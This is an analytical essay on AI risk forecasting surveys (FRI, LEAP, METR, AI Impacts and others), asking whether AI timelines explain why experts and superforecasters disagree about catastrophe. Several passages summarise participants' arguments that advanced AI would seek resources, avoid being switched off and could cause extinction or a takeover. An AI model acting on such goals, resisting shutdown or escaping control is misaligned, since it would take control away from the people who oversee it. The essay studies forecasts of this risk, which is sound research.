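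The 94% would partly reflect the sceptic's confidence that people will stay in charge of powerful AI, which is a belief about safety, so it would support the timeline explanation less strongly than it appears to. To separate beliefs about timelines from beliefs about safety, FRI would have needed to ask when AI will outperform people at everything, including physical work, without mentioning who holds power. If the sceptics also put that centuries away, timelines would explain much of why their estimates for 2100 are low.

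One sceptic, whom the report calls James, said that their view of the risk would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. James expected AGI or superintelligence to take longer to arrive, and also thought that such a system would take time to become misaligned and a long time to try to kill everyone. Only the first of these delays is a timeline in the usual sense, since the other two would come after the technology exists.

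### Goals, survival and society's response

Rosenberg and colleagues name three disagreements about AI besides how soon it will far surpass people. One is whether advanced systems would develop goals that lead them to kill everyone. Concerned participants argued that almost any ambitious goal gives an AI reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, an idea called instrumental convergence. They also thought an AI trained to pursue a safe goal could pursue a different one in new circumstances. Sceptics replied that few possible goals are hostile, that deception and violence have serious drawbacks, and that systems trained on human data would probably absorb human values.

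The groups' estimates for different routes to extinction support the idea that this matters, because the gap is widest where the danger depends on the AI's own goals. For extinction by 2100 that an AI causes intentionally, the concerned group's median was 12% and the sceptics' was 0.02%, a ratio of 600. For extinction through human misuse of AI, the medians were 0.5% and 0.03%, a ratio of about 17. If the groups differed only about when powerful AI would arrive, the ratios should be more alike, unless misuse requires much less capable systems.

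The concerned group's answers about alignment support the same conclusion. If researchers had a theoretical solution by 2030 that most people who had thought carefully about it accepted, the group's median risk would fall to 2%. The sceptics' would stay at 0.10%, because they already assumed that AI would be controllable or harmless.

The groups also disagreed about how hard it would be to kill everyone. As in the tournament, sceptics pointed to people in remote places and to the number of things that would all have to go wrong. Concerned participants tended to think that an AI willing and able to kill most people would have little reason to spare the rest. When FRI asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics' median was 1%, about eight times their final estimate for existential catastrophe. The concerned group's median was 32%, only 1.6 times its final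 estimate for existential catastrophe. The groups were still 32-fold apart on this less extreme outcome, so the difficulty of killing everyone rather than most people explains only part of the disagreement.

Participants also disagreed about how society would respond. Sceptics expected dangers to become visible early and people to react with regulation, better safeguards or a refusal to deploy the systems. Concerned participants thought that commercial and military competition would push developers to take risks, and some considered the leading laboratories already reckless. Timelines matter to this disagreement because institutions would have less time to act if advanced AI arrived early.

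### Trust in theoretical arguments

These disputes rested on a disagreement about what counts as good evidence. The sceptics distrusted long chains of untested reasoning and started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group gave more weight to theory and thought that past rates of change were a poor guide to something as new as AI. Its members often compared AI to the arrival of humans, which led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents.

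A concerned participant, called Teshi in the report, described how the two groups calculate the risk differently. Sceptics list the events that must all happen for humanity to die out, multiply their probabilities and get a small chance of extinction. Many concerned participants instead list the events that must all happen for humanity to survive, and get a small chance of survival. Two people who agree on AI timelines could therefore reach opposite conclusions.

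Each group also trusted its own kind of expert. The concerned group's median estimate would fall from 25% to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates by 2030. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question would not change their estimates. The sceptics' median estimate would rise to 1% if the median superforecaster in the tournament came to put the chance of extinction at 5% or more. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly treated such changes of mind as a sign of important new evidence, but only when they trusted the reasoning of the people changing their minds.

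This difference in outlook could affect timelines as well as risk estimates. People who trust extrapolations of computing power tend to expect powerful AI early, and people who trust theoretical arguments about AI goals tend to expect it to be dangerous. If the same people tend to trust both, short timelines and high risk estimates will go together even where neither causes the other. FRI recruited many of the concerned participants through Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism community, where such arguments are common, so the study cannot separate the effect of technical knowledge from that of the community's habits of thought.

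## A large panel asked about slow and rapid AI progress

FRI picked the participants in its 2023 debate because they disagreed. In June 2025 it started a much larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), and recruited people mainly for their standing in their fields. Panelists answer new forecasting questions about AI every month for three years. In spring 2026 FRI asked them when AGI will arrive and how likely a catastrophe is if AI progress is slow or rapid. Their answers help show whether experts expect powerful AI sooner and how much the pace of progress affects their risk estimates. The timeline explanation depends on both.

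When the Forecasting Research Institute published its first results, the panel had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. More than half of the computer scientists were professors. Twenty of the industry group worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and the policy group came from organisations such as RAND, Brookings and Epoch AI. LEAP also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. The public group is mostly people who were especially engaged in earlier studies, so FRI weights their answers to match the national population.

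LEAP's medians depend much less on who happened to take part than those of the 2022 tournament, which had only about 30 AI experts. But more than half of LEAP's experts are economists and policy researchers, and few members are known to work at the companies that build the most capable models. The panel is therefore more useful for comparing AI professionals in general with superforecasters than for learning what people who train frontier systems believe.

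### AGI dates that no longer differ

LEAP's eighth wave of questions ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. For this wave, the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of human professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. Panelists estimated the chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year this will happen if it does.

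| Question | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AGI before 2100 (median) | 80% | 80% |
| Year of AGI, if it arrives before 2100 (median) | 2050 | 2047 |
| Year AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success (median) | 2030 | 2028 |
| AI's impact by 2040 is at least comparable to agriculture's (average) | 35% | 31.5% |
| Share expecting AI to be good for the US over the next 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% |

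If the two groups have the same timelines, timelines can't explain a difference between their risk estimates, even if arrival dates strongly affect how people see the danger. If anything, these medians would lead superforecasters to give slightly higher risk estimates than experts. Both groups also give a 20% chance that AGI will not arrive this century, which matters more than their median dates if the danger comes all at once.

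However, two groups can have the same median date and still disagree about the next few years. Experts put a 25% chance on AGI by 2039 if it arrives this century, or about 20% overall, but FRI's summary has no equivalent figure for superforecasters. The best evidence on early dates comes from a question about rapid progress by 2030, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, compared their own survey with LEAP's answers from February 2026. The median LEAP expert gave rapid progress a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 15%. The two groups therefore still differ slightly about the earliest dates, which would have given society the least time to prepare.

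Two groups can also agree about AGI and still disagree about economic growth, the milestone on which the tournament's two groups had differed most. In the same LEAP wave, experts gave a median forecast of 3.0% for annual US growth in the late 2040s, and superforecasters gave 2.5%. The gap is modest, and both figures are far below the 15% that defines transformative AI.

Something other than timelines seems to separate the groups' attitudes toward AI. Superforecasters expect AGI slightly sooner than experts do, but a larger share of them think AI will be good for the United States. Experts are also more likely to think AI will make people worse at forming meaningful relationships (68.4% versus 50.9%). These questions are not about catastrophe, and someone could expect AI to be very beneficial overall and still see a 5% chance of disaster.

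### Profession and expected progress

If working closely with AI shortens people's timelines, the industry group should expect faster progress than the economists. In the first three waves, FRI compared every pair of expert groups on questions where a higher or lower answer clearly meant more progress. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons (7.8%) were statistically significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about 20. The excess is hard to interpret because the same people answered all the questions, so one unusual group could produce several significant results. Most groups had about 70 people, so the tests could also have missed small differences.

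Individual experts disagree a great deal. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy et al., 2025) attributes about half of the variation in expert forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. Someone's profession does little to predict which side of those disagreements they are on.

The February 2026 answers on rapid progress by 2030 fit this pattern. The median probability was 23% for industry and policy experts together, 20% for economists and 15% for computer scientists. The computer scientists, who presumably know most about how the systems work, gave the same median as the superforecasters. This is some evidence against the idea that technical knowledge leads people to expect powerful AI sooner. The comparison is imperfect, though, because LEAP recruited economists who work on AI, and they may follow the technology nearly as closely as the computer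 scientists.

Superforecasters expected somewhat less progress than experts in the first three waves. Their forecasts were statistically indistinguishable from experts' in 69% of cases, lower in 26% and higher in 4%. For instance, the median expert expected autonomous vehicles to provide 20% of US rideshare trips by the end of 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 8%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the same tendency in the fourth wave. The public differed from experts much more often, predicting less progress in 71% of cases.

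### Catastrophe under each scenario

In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability of an AI catastrophe on two different suppositions. With slow progress, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. With rapid progress, it can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. The experts' medians were:

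| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The best test of the timeline explanation would be to compare these figures with the superforecasters' medians for the same scenarios. But FRI's summary of the wave gives scenario medians only for experts as a whole, not for superforecasters, the public or the separate expert groups.

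The experts' own answers still limit how much of the gap timelines could explain. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of catastrophe by 2100 was 5.6 times the superforecasters'. In LEAP, the experts' estimate is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. So if two people accepted the LEAP experts' estimates for both scenarios, but one was certain of rapid progress and the other of slow progress, their own estimates would differ by a factor of five, slightly less than the two groups' did in 2022.

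Actual differences in expectations are much smaller than that. The median LEAP expert gives rapid progress a probability five percentage points higher than the median superforecaster does. Moving five points of probability from the slow scenario to the rapid one adds only 0.4 points to the estimate for 2100, since the estimates under the two scenarios differ by eight points.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the ninth-wave experts' estimates as 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050 without mentioning a scenario, so these are presumably their overall views. Both figures are about a quarter of the way from the estimate for slow progress to the one for rapid progress. An expert with these views who became certain of slow progress would halve their 2050 estimate, from 2% to 1%. By comparison, the tournament's AI experts put the same risk about seven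 times as high as its superforecasters did.

These answers also give an idea of how quickly experts think preparation reduces the risk. Suppose rapid progress means AGI in about 2030 and slow progress means AGI in about 2060. If the extra 30 years of preparation explained the whole fivefold difference, the risk would halve about every 13 years. The true rate would be slower, because slow progress also means fewer years of exposure before 2100 and a greater chance that AGI never arrives. For preparation to explain the tournament's extinction gap, the risk would have to halve every five years.

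In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it gives governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would kill as much as a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first.

Experts seem to think the danger is spread over decades. In the rapid scenario, AI already rivals the best humans in 2030, but experts put the probability of a catastrophe by then at only 1%. Their estimate rises to 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. Half of the risk therefore comes after 2050, when there would have been 20 years for further safety work but also for AI to become far more capable.

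FRI asked about catastrophes from any cause as well as from AI. This avoids a weakness of the survey after the 2022 tournament, whose conditional question did not specify AI. With rapid progress, the median estimate of the risk by 2100 was 15% for any catastrophe and 10% for one caused by AI. The median expert attributed about 67% of the total risk to AI in that scenario and about 30% in the slow one. Although medians can't be combined exactly, these figures imply a risk of roughly 5% from other causes in both scenarios. Supposing rapid progress appears to have made experts more pessimistic about AI in particular, rather than about everything.

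### Agreement about smaller harms

The summary does include superforecasters' answers about a much less severe outcome, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Their median estimate was 70%, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. Experts and superforecasters both gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2035. They most often imagined cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure.

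Superforecasters clearly do not dismiss harm from AI in general. But this result is little evidence of their view of catastrophe, because 50 deaths is a tiny fraction of the roughly 800 million that would amount to a tenth of humanity. In the 2023 debate, the sceptics took misuse of AI seriously and still gave very low probabilities of extinction. Forecasters who agree about accidents could likewise disagree sharply about whether one could grow into a global disaster.

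Both groups also gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. But a restriction could be a sign of either competent regulation or serious danger, so two people could give it the same probability for opposite reasons.

### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

LEAP's scenarios come from its first wave, in which panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. They then predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each one as the best match for AI at that time. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress, which FRI at first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

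Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress. In that scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. It makes songs as good as a major record label's and does an hour's work as well as a competent human assistant. Robots in some homes can make coffee and unload the dishwasher. The panelists weren't offered a scenario in which AI barely improves, and Bouchard thought this could push their answers upwards.

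Panelists disagreed about how demanding the slow scenario was. One of the report's authors replied to Bouchard that some panelists thought AI had already reached it, and that panelists had to choose the closest match, so an even slower future would still count as slow. The software part of the scenario has become closer since then. In May 2026 METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, found that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80% success rate on tasks that take people about three hours. The slow scenario requires AI to complete only half of the eight-hour jobs.

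Bouchard also objected to treating a share of the panel as a probability. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked through an example. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. The average share is:

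0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

This is the best answer under LEAP's scoring rule, which penalises the square of the error. If the penalty were proportional to the error, the best answer would be 20%, the most likely share. Both answers differ from the expert's own probability of 23%. Many panelists probably ignored these subtleties and gave their own probability of rapid progress. One superforecaster, David Mathers, admitted misreading the question.

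FRI corrected the report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It made the same change in *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel. Karger defended the form of the question, arguing that FRI can check in 2030 which scenario the panel chooses, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "really" rapid. titotal accepted that some questions need to be checkable but recommended also asking panelists for their own probabilities.

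The confusion between shares and probabilities does not undermine the ninth-wave estimates of catastrophe, because those questions asked panelists to suppose a scenario and estimate the risk, not to predict how the panel would vote. It does matter when someone uses first-wave answers to weight the scenarios, for instance to calculate how much a difference in timelines should affect a group's overall estimate.

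The slow scenario in the ninth wave still includes useful AI assistants and some household robots, and the experts' 2% is their estimate of the risk in that world. They might have given a lower figure if the scenario had progress stopping in 2025, and a comparison between stagnation and rapid progress could then show a ratio greater than five. Timelines could explain more of a disagreement between two people if one of them expected AI to stagnate, but few superforecasters can expect that if their median date for AGI is 2047.

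Estimates of small probabilities can also depend on how people enter them. Bouchard cites a 2023 FRI survey in which the median estimate of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and were given examples such as the chance of a lightning strike. The LEAP author considered this a problem with measuring low probabilities, not with scenario questions as such. The experts' 0.08% estimate for catastrophe by 2030 may therefore be less reliable than their larger estimates for 2100.

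### Supposing that AI research speeds up

A smaller study did ask both experts and superforecasters for answers under the same assumptions. In 2025, METR and FRI surveyed eight people with experience in AI research or forecasting AI progress, and ten superforecasters. They estimated the chance that AI progress would at least triple in speed before 2029, perhaps because AI systems had taken over much of the research.

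METR measured progress by "effective compute", which combines the computing power developers use with improvements in their algorithms. If an algorithm gets the same performance from half the computing power, effective compute doubles. A threefold acceleration meant effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

The experts' median for this was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. Participants then supposed that tests had shown AI doing better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median rose only to 20.5%, but the superforecasters' rose to 18%. Supposing that AI had succeeded on day-long research tasks made little difference, because many participants already expected AI to master those by 2027. Most of the disagreement about the pace of progress was therefore about whether AI would master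 month-long projects, which evaluators could measure.

The participants also considered four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy use within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median estimates were above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. Both groups' estimates rose by similar proportions when they supposed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration in AI progress, and the gap did not close. For example, if acceleration doubled estimates of 18% and 0.5% to 36% and 1%, the ratio between them would stay at 36 and the gap in percentage points would double.

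The timeline explanation predicts the opposite. The groups nearly agreed about how fast AI would progress when they assumed the same test results, but they still disagreed about the consequences even when they assumed the same fast progress. According to METR, the superforecasters pointed to physical and technical barriers and expected people to intervene.

Some of the remaining gap may exist because the groups imagined different technology. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were divided on this. A more explicit scenario might have brought the groups closer. METR calls the study a pilot and its results only suggestive. Participants' answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude, so replacing one or two people could have changed the medians considerably.

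### Disagreement about AI and about its effects

For their economics survey, Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public about the same three scenarios. They wanted to test Cunningham's 2025 argument that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." If Cunningham was right, people who assume the same AI capabilities should make similar economic forecasts.

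The medians for annual US growth in the late 2040s don't support this:

| Group | No supposition | Rapid AI progress by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The gap between AI experts' and superforecasters' estimates grows from 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points when both groups assume rapid progress. Both groups thought rapid progress was unlikely, so much of their disagreement about its effects didn't show in the estimates they gave without that assumption. The same was true in the survey after the 2022 tournament.

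Karger and colleagues then calculated how much of the disagreement between individuals came from each source. They combined the slow and moderate scenarios and compared them with the rapid one. The two kinds of disagreement are:

Disagreement about progress = variance of P(rapid) across forecasters × (difference in expected growth between scenarios)²

Disagreement about effects = average, across scenarios, of the variance in forecasters' expected growth

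For the economists' forecasts of growth in 2030, disagreement about progress made up 0.3% of the total variance, and disagreement about effects made up 16.1%. The rest was uncertainty within each economist's own forecasts. So disagreement about effects was about 98% of the disagreement between economists. The pattern was the same for employment, household income and inequality, and among AI experts and superforecasters.

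The method does not always produce this answer. In an invented example, one forecaster gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects 8% growth if it happens, while another gives it a 10% chance and expects 6%. Both expect similar growth without rapid progress. Disagreement about the chance of rapid progress then accounts for about 11% of the total variance, and disagreement about its effects accounts for about 3%.

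Still, the result supports a narrower claim than it first appears to, because most of the 16.1% counted as disagreement about AI's effects is disagreement about growth in worlds where AI does not surpass people at most tasks. Some of that disagreement probably concerns ageing populations or government policy and has nothing to do with AI. About 10.5 of the 16.1 points come from the combined slow and moderate scenario and only 5.6 from the rapid one. This is mainly because economists give the combined scenario an 86% chance, which gives it a large weight. Their forecasts differ more within the rapid scenario, with a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points compared with 0.5.

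Karger and colleagues acknowledge that people may also have pictured different capabilities within the same scenario. One person might imagine AI that only just counts as rapid progress, and another something far beyond it. The calculation would then treat part of their disagreement about progress as disagreement about effects. The researchers judged from the written explanations that this happened too rarely to change the result. The sample may also be unusual, since only 147 of the 4,866 experts they contacted completed the survey.

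A comparison that doesn't rely on the suppositions supports the same conclusion. Economists who gave rapid progress an above-median probability had only slightly higher overall growth forecasts than the others, and the two groups' forecasts overlapped heavily.

The result for growth may not apply to catastrophe, because estimates of catastrophe depend more on the pace of AI progress. Moving from slow to rapid progress raises the economists' growth forecast for 2030 from 2.0% to 3.3%, but it multiplies the LEAP experts' estimate of catastrophe by five. Disagreement about progress should therefore explain a larger share of disagreement about catastrophe than of disagreement about growth, though the effect could still be small in absolute terms. In February 2026, the middle half of LEAP's experts gave rapid progress a probability between 10% and 30%. If two experts at opposite ends of that range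 shared the panel's median estimate of catastrophe in each scenario, and the expert at 10% gave the other 20 points to slow progress, their estimates of catastrophe by 2100 would be only 1.6 percentage points apart. The medians of the tournament's AI experts and superforecasters were almost ten points apart.

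## Surveys of AI researchers

The studies so far mostly compare AI experts with generalist forecasters, but surveys of AI researchers allow comparisons within the field. If close engagement with AI shortens people's timelines and so raises their risk estimates, the most engaged researchers should expect powerful AI sooner than their colleagues do and worry about it more.

### The AI Impacts survey

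In October 2023 AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, sent a survey invitation to every author it could reach who had published in 2022 at one of six leading venues for AI research. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that 2,778 people replied, a response rate of 15%. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and AI Impacts offered $50 for taking part.

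Most respondents forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Other respondents, chosen at random, forecast when machines would be able to do every occupation, and their combined forecast did not reach 50% until 2116. The two milestones are nearly the same, so much of the 69-year difference probably comes from the wording.

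AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) included four questions about extreme harm. Every respondent received the last question in the table and one of the other three, chosen at random. The published survey gives the exact wordings and averages.

| Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, because people cannot control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
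| AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| The long-run impact is "extremely bad", supposing high-level machine intelligence exists | 5% | 9% |

Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Yet respondents' median estimate for it was higher. The mean was lowest for the last question, which asked them to divide 100% among five outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. A difference of a few percentage points between groups of researchers is therefore no larger than what wording can produce.

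AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to wordings of the question with or without a 100-year deadline. Removing the deadline left the median unchanged and raised the mean by only 1.8 points, although people who expect powerful AI late should give higher estimates without one. However, a century is a long time for people who expect high-level machine intelligence around 2047, so a deadline of 2050 might have mattered much more.

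The researchers' median of 5% within 100 years is about 13 times the tournament superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by 2100. Part of the difference arises because the researchers' figure includes disempowerment and the superforecasters' does not. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods acknowledges that it is unclear how much of the 5% represents literal extinction, and that the share may be low.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and said in the FAQ that the results would be out soon, but it does not seem to have published them. The latest published answers are therefore three years old.

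### Thought, experience and region

Respondents who said they had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of machines smarter than humans gave a median extinction risk of 9%, compared with 5% among those who had thought about them little or very little. Grace and colleagues point out that being worried may lead people to think more about the subject. They don't report whether those who had thought more about it also expected high-level machine intelligence sooner, so timelines could explain anywhere from none to all of the four-point difference.

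Another table in the paper suggests a far larger effect, with 71% of those who had thought a lot giving more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, against 34% of the others. This must be a mistake, because the paper gives a median of 5% for the same group on the same question, and if 71% of the answers were above 10%, the median would be too.

The 5% median among people who had barely considered the issue is some evidence that researchers who worry about AI didn't inflate the results by being keener to take the survey. AI Impacts argues that someone who can hardly remember thinking about a subject is unlikely to have joined a survey because of it. About 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of such machines.

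Experience in the field had little connection with researchers' timelines or their estimates of catastrophe. Of those with at least five years in their field, 54% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 48% of those with at least 20 years. The share was 62% among people with at least 100 citations and 56% among those with at least 10,000. Neither citations nor years in the field had a significant effect on timelines, though each of those comparisons included only about 200 people. If technical knowledge made people expect powerful AI sooner and fear it more, the most experienced researchers should have shown some sign of this.

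Where researchers took their first degree is the only characteristic for which Grace and colleagues report a clear difference in both timelines and risk. Those who studied in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the rest. Their median estimate of extinction risk was 10%, against 5% among those who studied in Europe or North America. This pattern fits the idea that experts give higher risk estimates because they expect advanced AI sooner. But it did not appear in answers to the question about long-run impact. Researchers educated in Asia and in North America both gave a median probability of 5% to an extremely bad outcome, and those educated in Asia gave a higher median to an extremely good one, 15% against 10%. People educated on different continents also differ in many other ways that could affect both their timelines and their risk estimates.

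### What the least concerned had not heard of

People who publish AI research have not necessarily encountered arguments about its dangers. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, measured knowledge of AI and knowledge of these arguments separately. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The others included about 100 doctoral students, some LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from a fellowship in Cambridge. Of the 111 people who responded, two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked in AI safety.

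Respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety. One of the safety ideas was instrumental convergence, the 2023 debate's argument about AI seeking resources. About 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name, compared with 2% for logistic regression, a basic statistical method.

The people who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with agreement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, which means a linear relationship between the two accounts for about 5% of the variation in agreement. With 111 people, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.40 to −0.05. Some differences on specific beliefs look larger. Only 15% of the people who knew about scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors,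 agreed that misbehaving AI can always be turned off, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field asked when people should build AGI, not when respondents expected it. Someone can want AGI soon without expecting it soon. Two of the statements are more closely related to expected timelines. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
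|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too distant to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Misbehaving AI can always be turned off | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

Safety researchers were more inclined than their colleagues to think that existing methods are enough for AGI, which suggests shorter timelines, and they were much more worried. This fits the timeline explanation, but it also fits the view that the two groups disagree about control, since safety researchers firmly rejected the idea that people can always turn an AI off. The statement that AGI is too distant to worry about is a poor measure of timelines because it combines a date with a judgement about what deserves worry. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 could reject it because they think 2060 is close enough to matter.

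The averages for safety researchers are all multiples of one-seventh, so they seem to come from only seven people. Those seven could produce most of the correlation between familiarity and concern. If their familiarity with instrumental convergence were 1.5 standard deviations above everyone else's, and familiarity made no difference to concern within each profession, the gap in concern between safety researchers and the others would still create a correlation of about −0.18 in the whole sample. The correlation may therefore show mainly that safety researchers know their own field and worry about AI.

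Field did not test whether familiarity and concern would still be related among people with the same timelines. The relationship could easily become too weak to detect. For example, suppose familiarity had a correlation of 0.3 with expecting AGI soon, and expecting AGI soon had a correlation of −0.4 with calling the risks overstated. Holding timelines fixed would then weaken the correlation between familiarity and calling the risks overstated from −0.23 to about −0.13, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero in a sample of 111.

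The survey also included a small experiment in which each respondent read one of four randomly assigned passages. One was a summary by the computer scientist Stuart Russell of the worry about misaligned AI. Another was from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of very powerful AI arriving soon, and a third was a news article that didn't mention AGI. Russell's passage should have raised concern if unfamiliarity were the main reason for low concern, and Aschenbrenner's should have if the reason were long timelines. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the passages had similar effects. Because only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each passage, and they read for less than five minutes, the experiment could have detected only a large change of mind.

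### Two kinds of expertise

The most concerned people in Field's survey knew slightly less about machine learning than the other respondents. If this holds more widely, technical engagement combines two things with opposite effects on concern, and the size of the gap between experts' and generalists' estimates depends on which kind of expert a study recruits.

Suppose each step up a scale of familiarity with safety arguments adds three percentage points to a person's risk estimate, and each step up a scale of machine-learning skill subtracts one. An engineer three steps above a superforecaster in skill and one step above in familiarity would give the same estimate as the superforecaster. A policy researcher one step above the superforecaster in skill and three steps above in familiarity would give an estimate eight points higher.

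The 2022 tournament offers some support for separating the two. Grace and colleagues report that its AI experts gave a median estimate of 3% for the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.49% to 10%. Specialists in nuclear weapons and biological risks gave a median of 2% (1% to about 4%). The highest median, 4.75%, came from 15 people who study existential risk in general. The AI experts therefore differed little from other specialists in catastrophe, despite their knowledge of AI. The superforecasters' interval, from 0.10% to 0.75%, was below all three medians.

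Reading about AI safety, like belonging to the effective altruism community, could both shorten people's timelines and raise their risk estimates. Years of building models, by contrast, might teach someone mostly about the models' limitations. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with safety research, but it is equally possible that people who find the arguments unconvincing stop reading about them.

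Neither survey separates out employees of frontier laboratories, who have the closest contact with the most capable systems. Grace and colleagues divide respondents only into industry and academia, and both groups gave a median extinction risk of 5%. In their survey, industry researchers were only 61% as common among respondents as among a sample of people who did not reply. In Field's survey, the industry group seems to have had about 14 people. "Industry" can cover both an engineer training a frontier model and a researcher improving a retailer's recommendations, so these results could hide a difference between frontier laboratory staff and academics.

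### People who already expect both

In February 2026, people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in existential risk work, answered questions about AGI and catastrophe. Fifty-nine agreed to have their answers published. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. The question did not specify AI as the cause, and at least one person included nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation.

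In this survey, AGI meant AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. The median date respondents gave for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. The middle half of the dates fell between 2031 and 2036, and the latest was 2045. Respondents therefore largely agreed about when AGI would arrive, though they disagreed widely about the danger.

Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25 (95% confidence interval from about −0.48 to just above zero), so timelines accounted for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. Those who expected AGI by 2032 also leaned towards putting more resources into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards putting in fewer.

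The weak correlation does not show that timelines matter little in general, because of a statistical effect called restricted range. When nearly everyone in a sample has a similar value on one measure, that measure can't account for much of the variation in another, even if it has a strong effect. If the relationship between dates and risk were the same in a wider population, with the same scatter around it, the correlation there would be:

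r(wide) = *k* × *r* / √(1 − *r*² + *k*² × *r*²)

Here *r* is the size of the correlation in the narrow group, and *k* is the spread of dates in the wider population divided by the spread in the narrow group. If *r* = 0.25 and *k* = 3, the correlation in the wider population would be about 0.61.

The slope, or how much risk estimates change with each year's difference in the predicted date, is a better guide here. Judging by their spread, the dates had a standard deviation of about four years, while the risk estimates had a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. With a correlation of −0.25, each year's delay therefore goes with a risk estimate about 1.5 points lower. The AI Impacts researchers' date of 2047 is about 13 years later than the safety leaders' average. At 1.5 points a year, this predicts an average risk of about 15% among the researchers, close to the 14.4% they gave for the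 next 100 years. Taken at face value, this calculation implies that timelines would explain nearly all of the difference between safety leaders and ordinary AI researchers.

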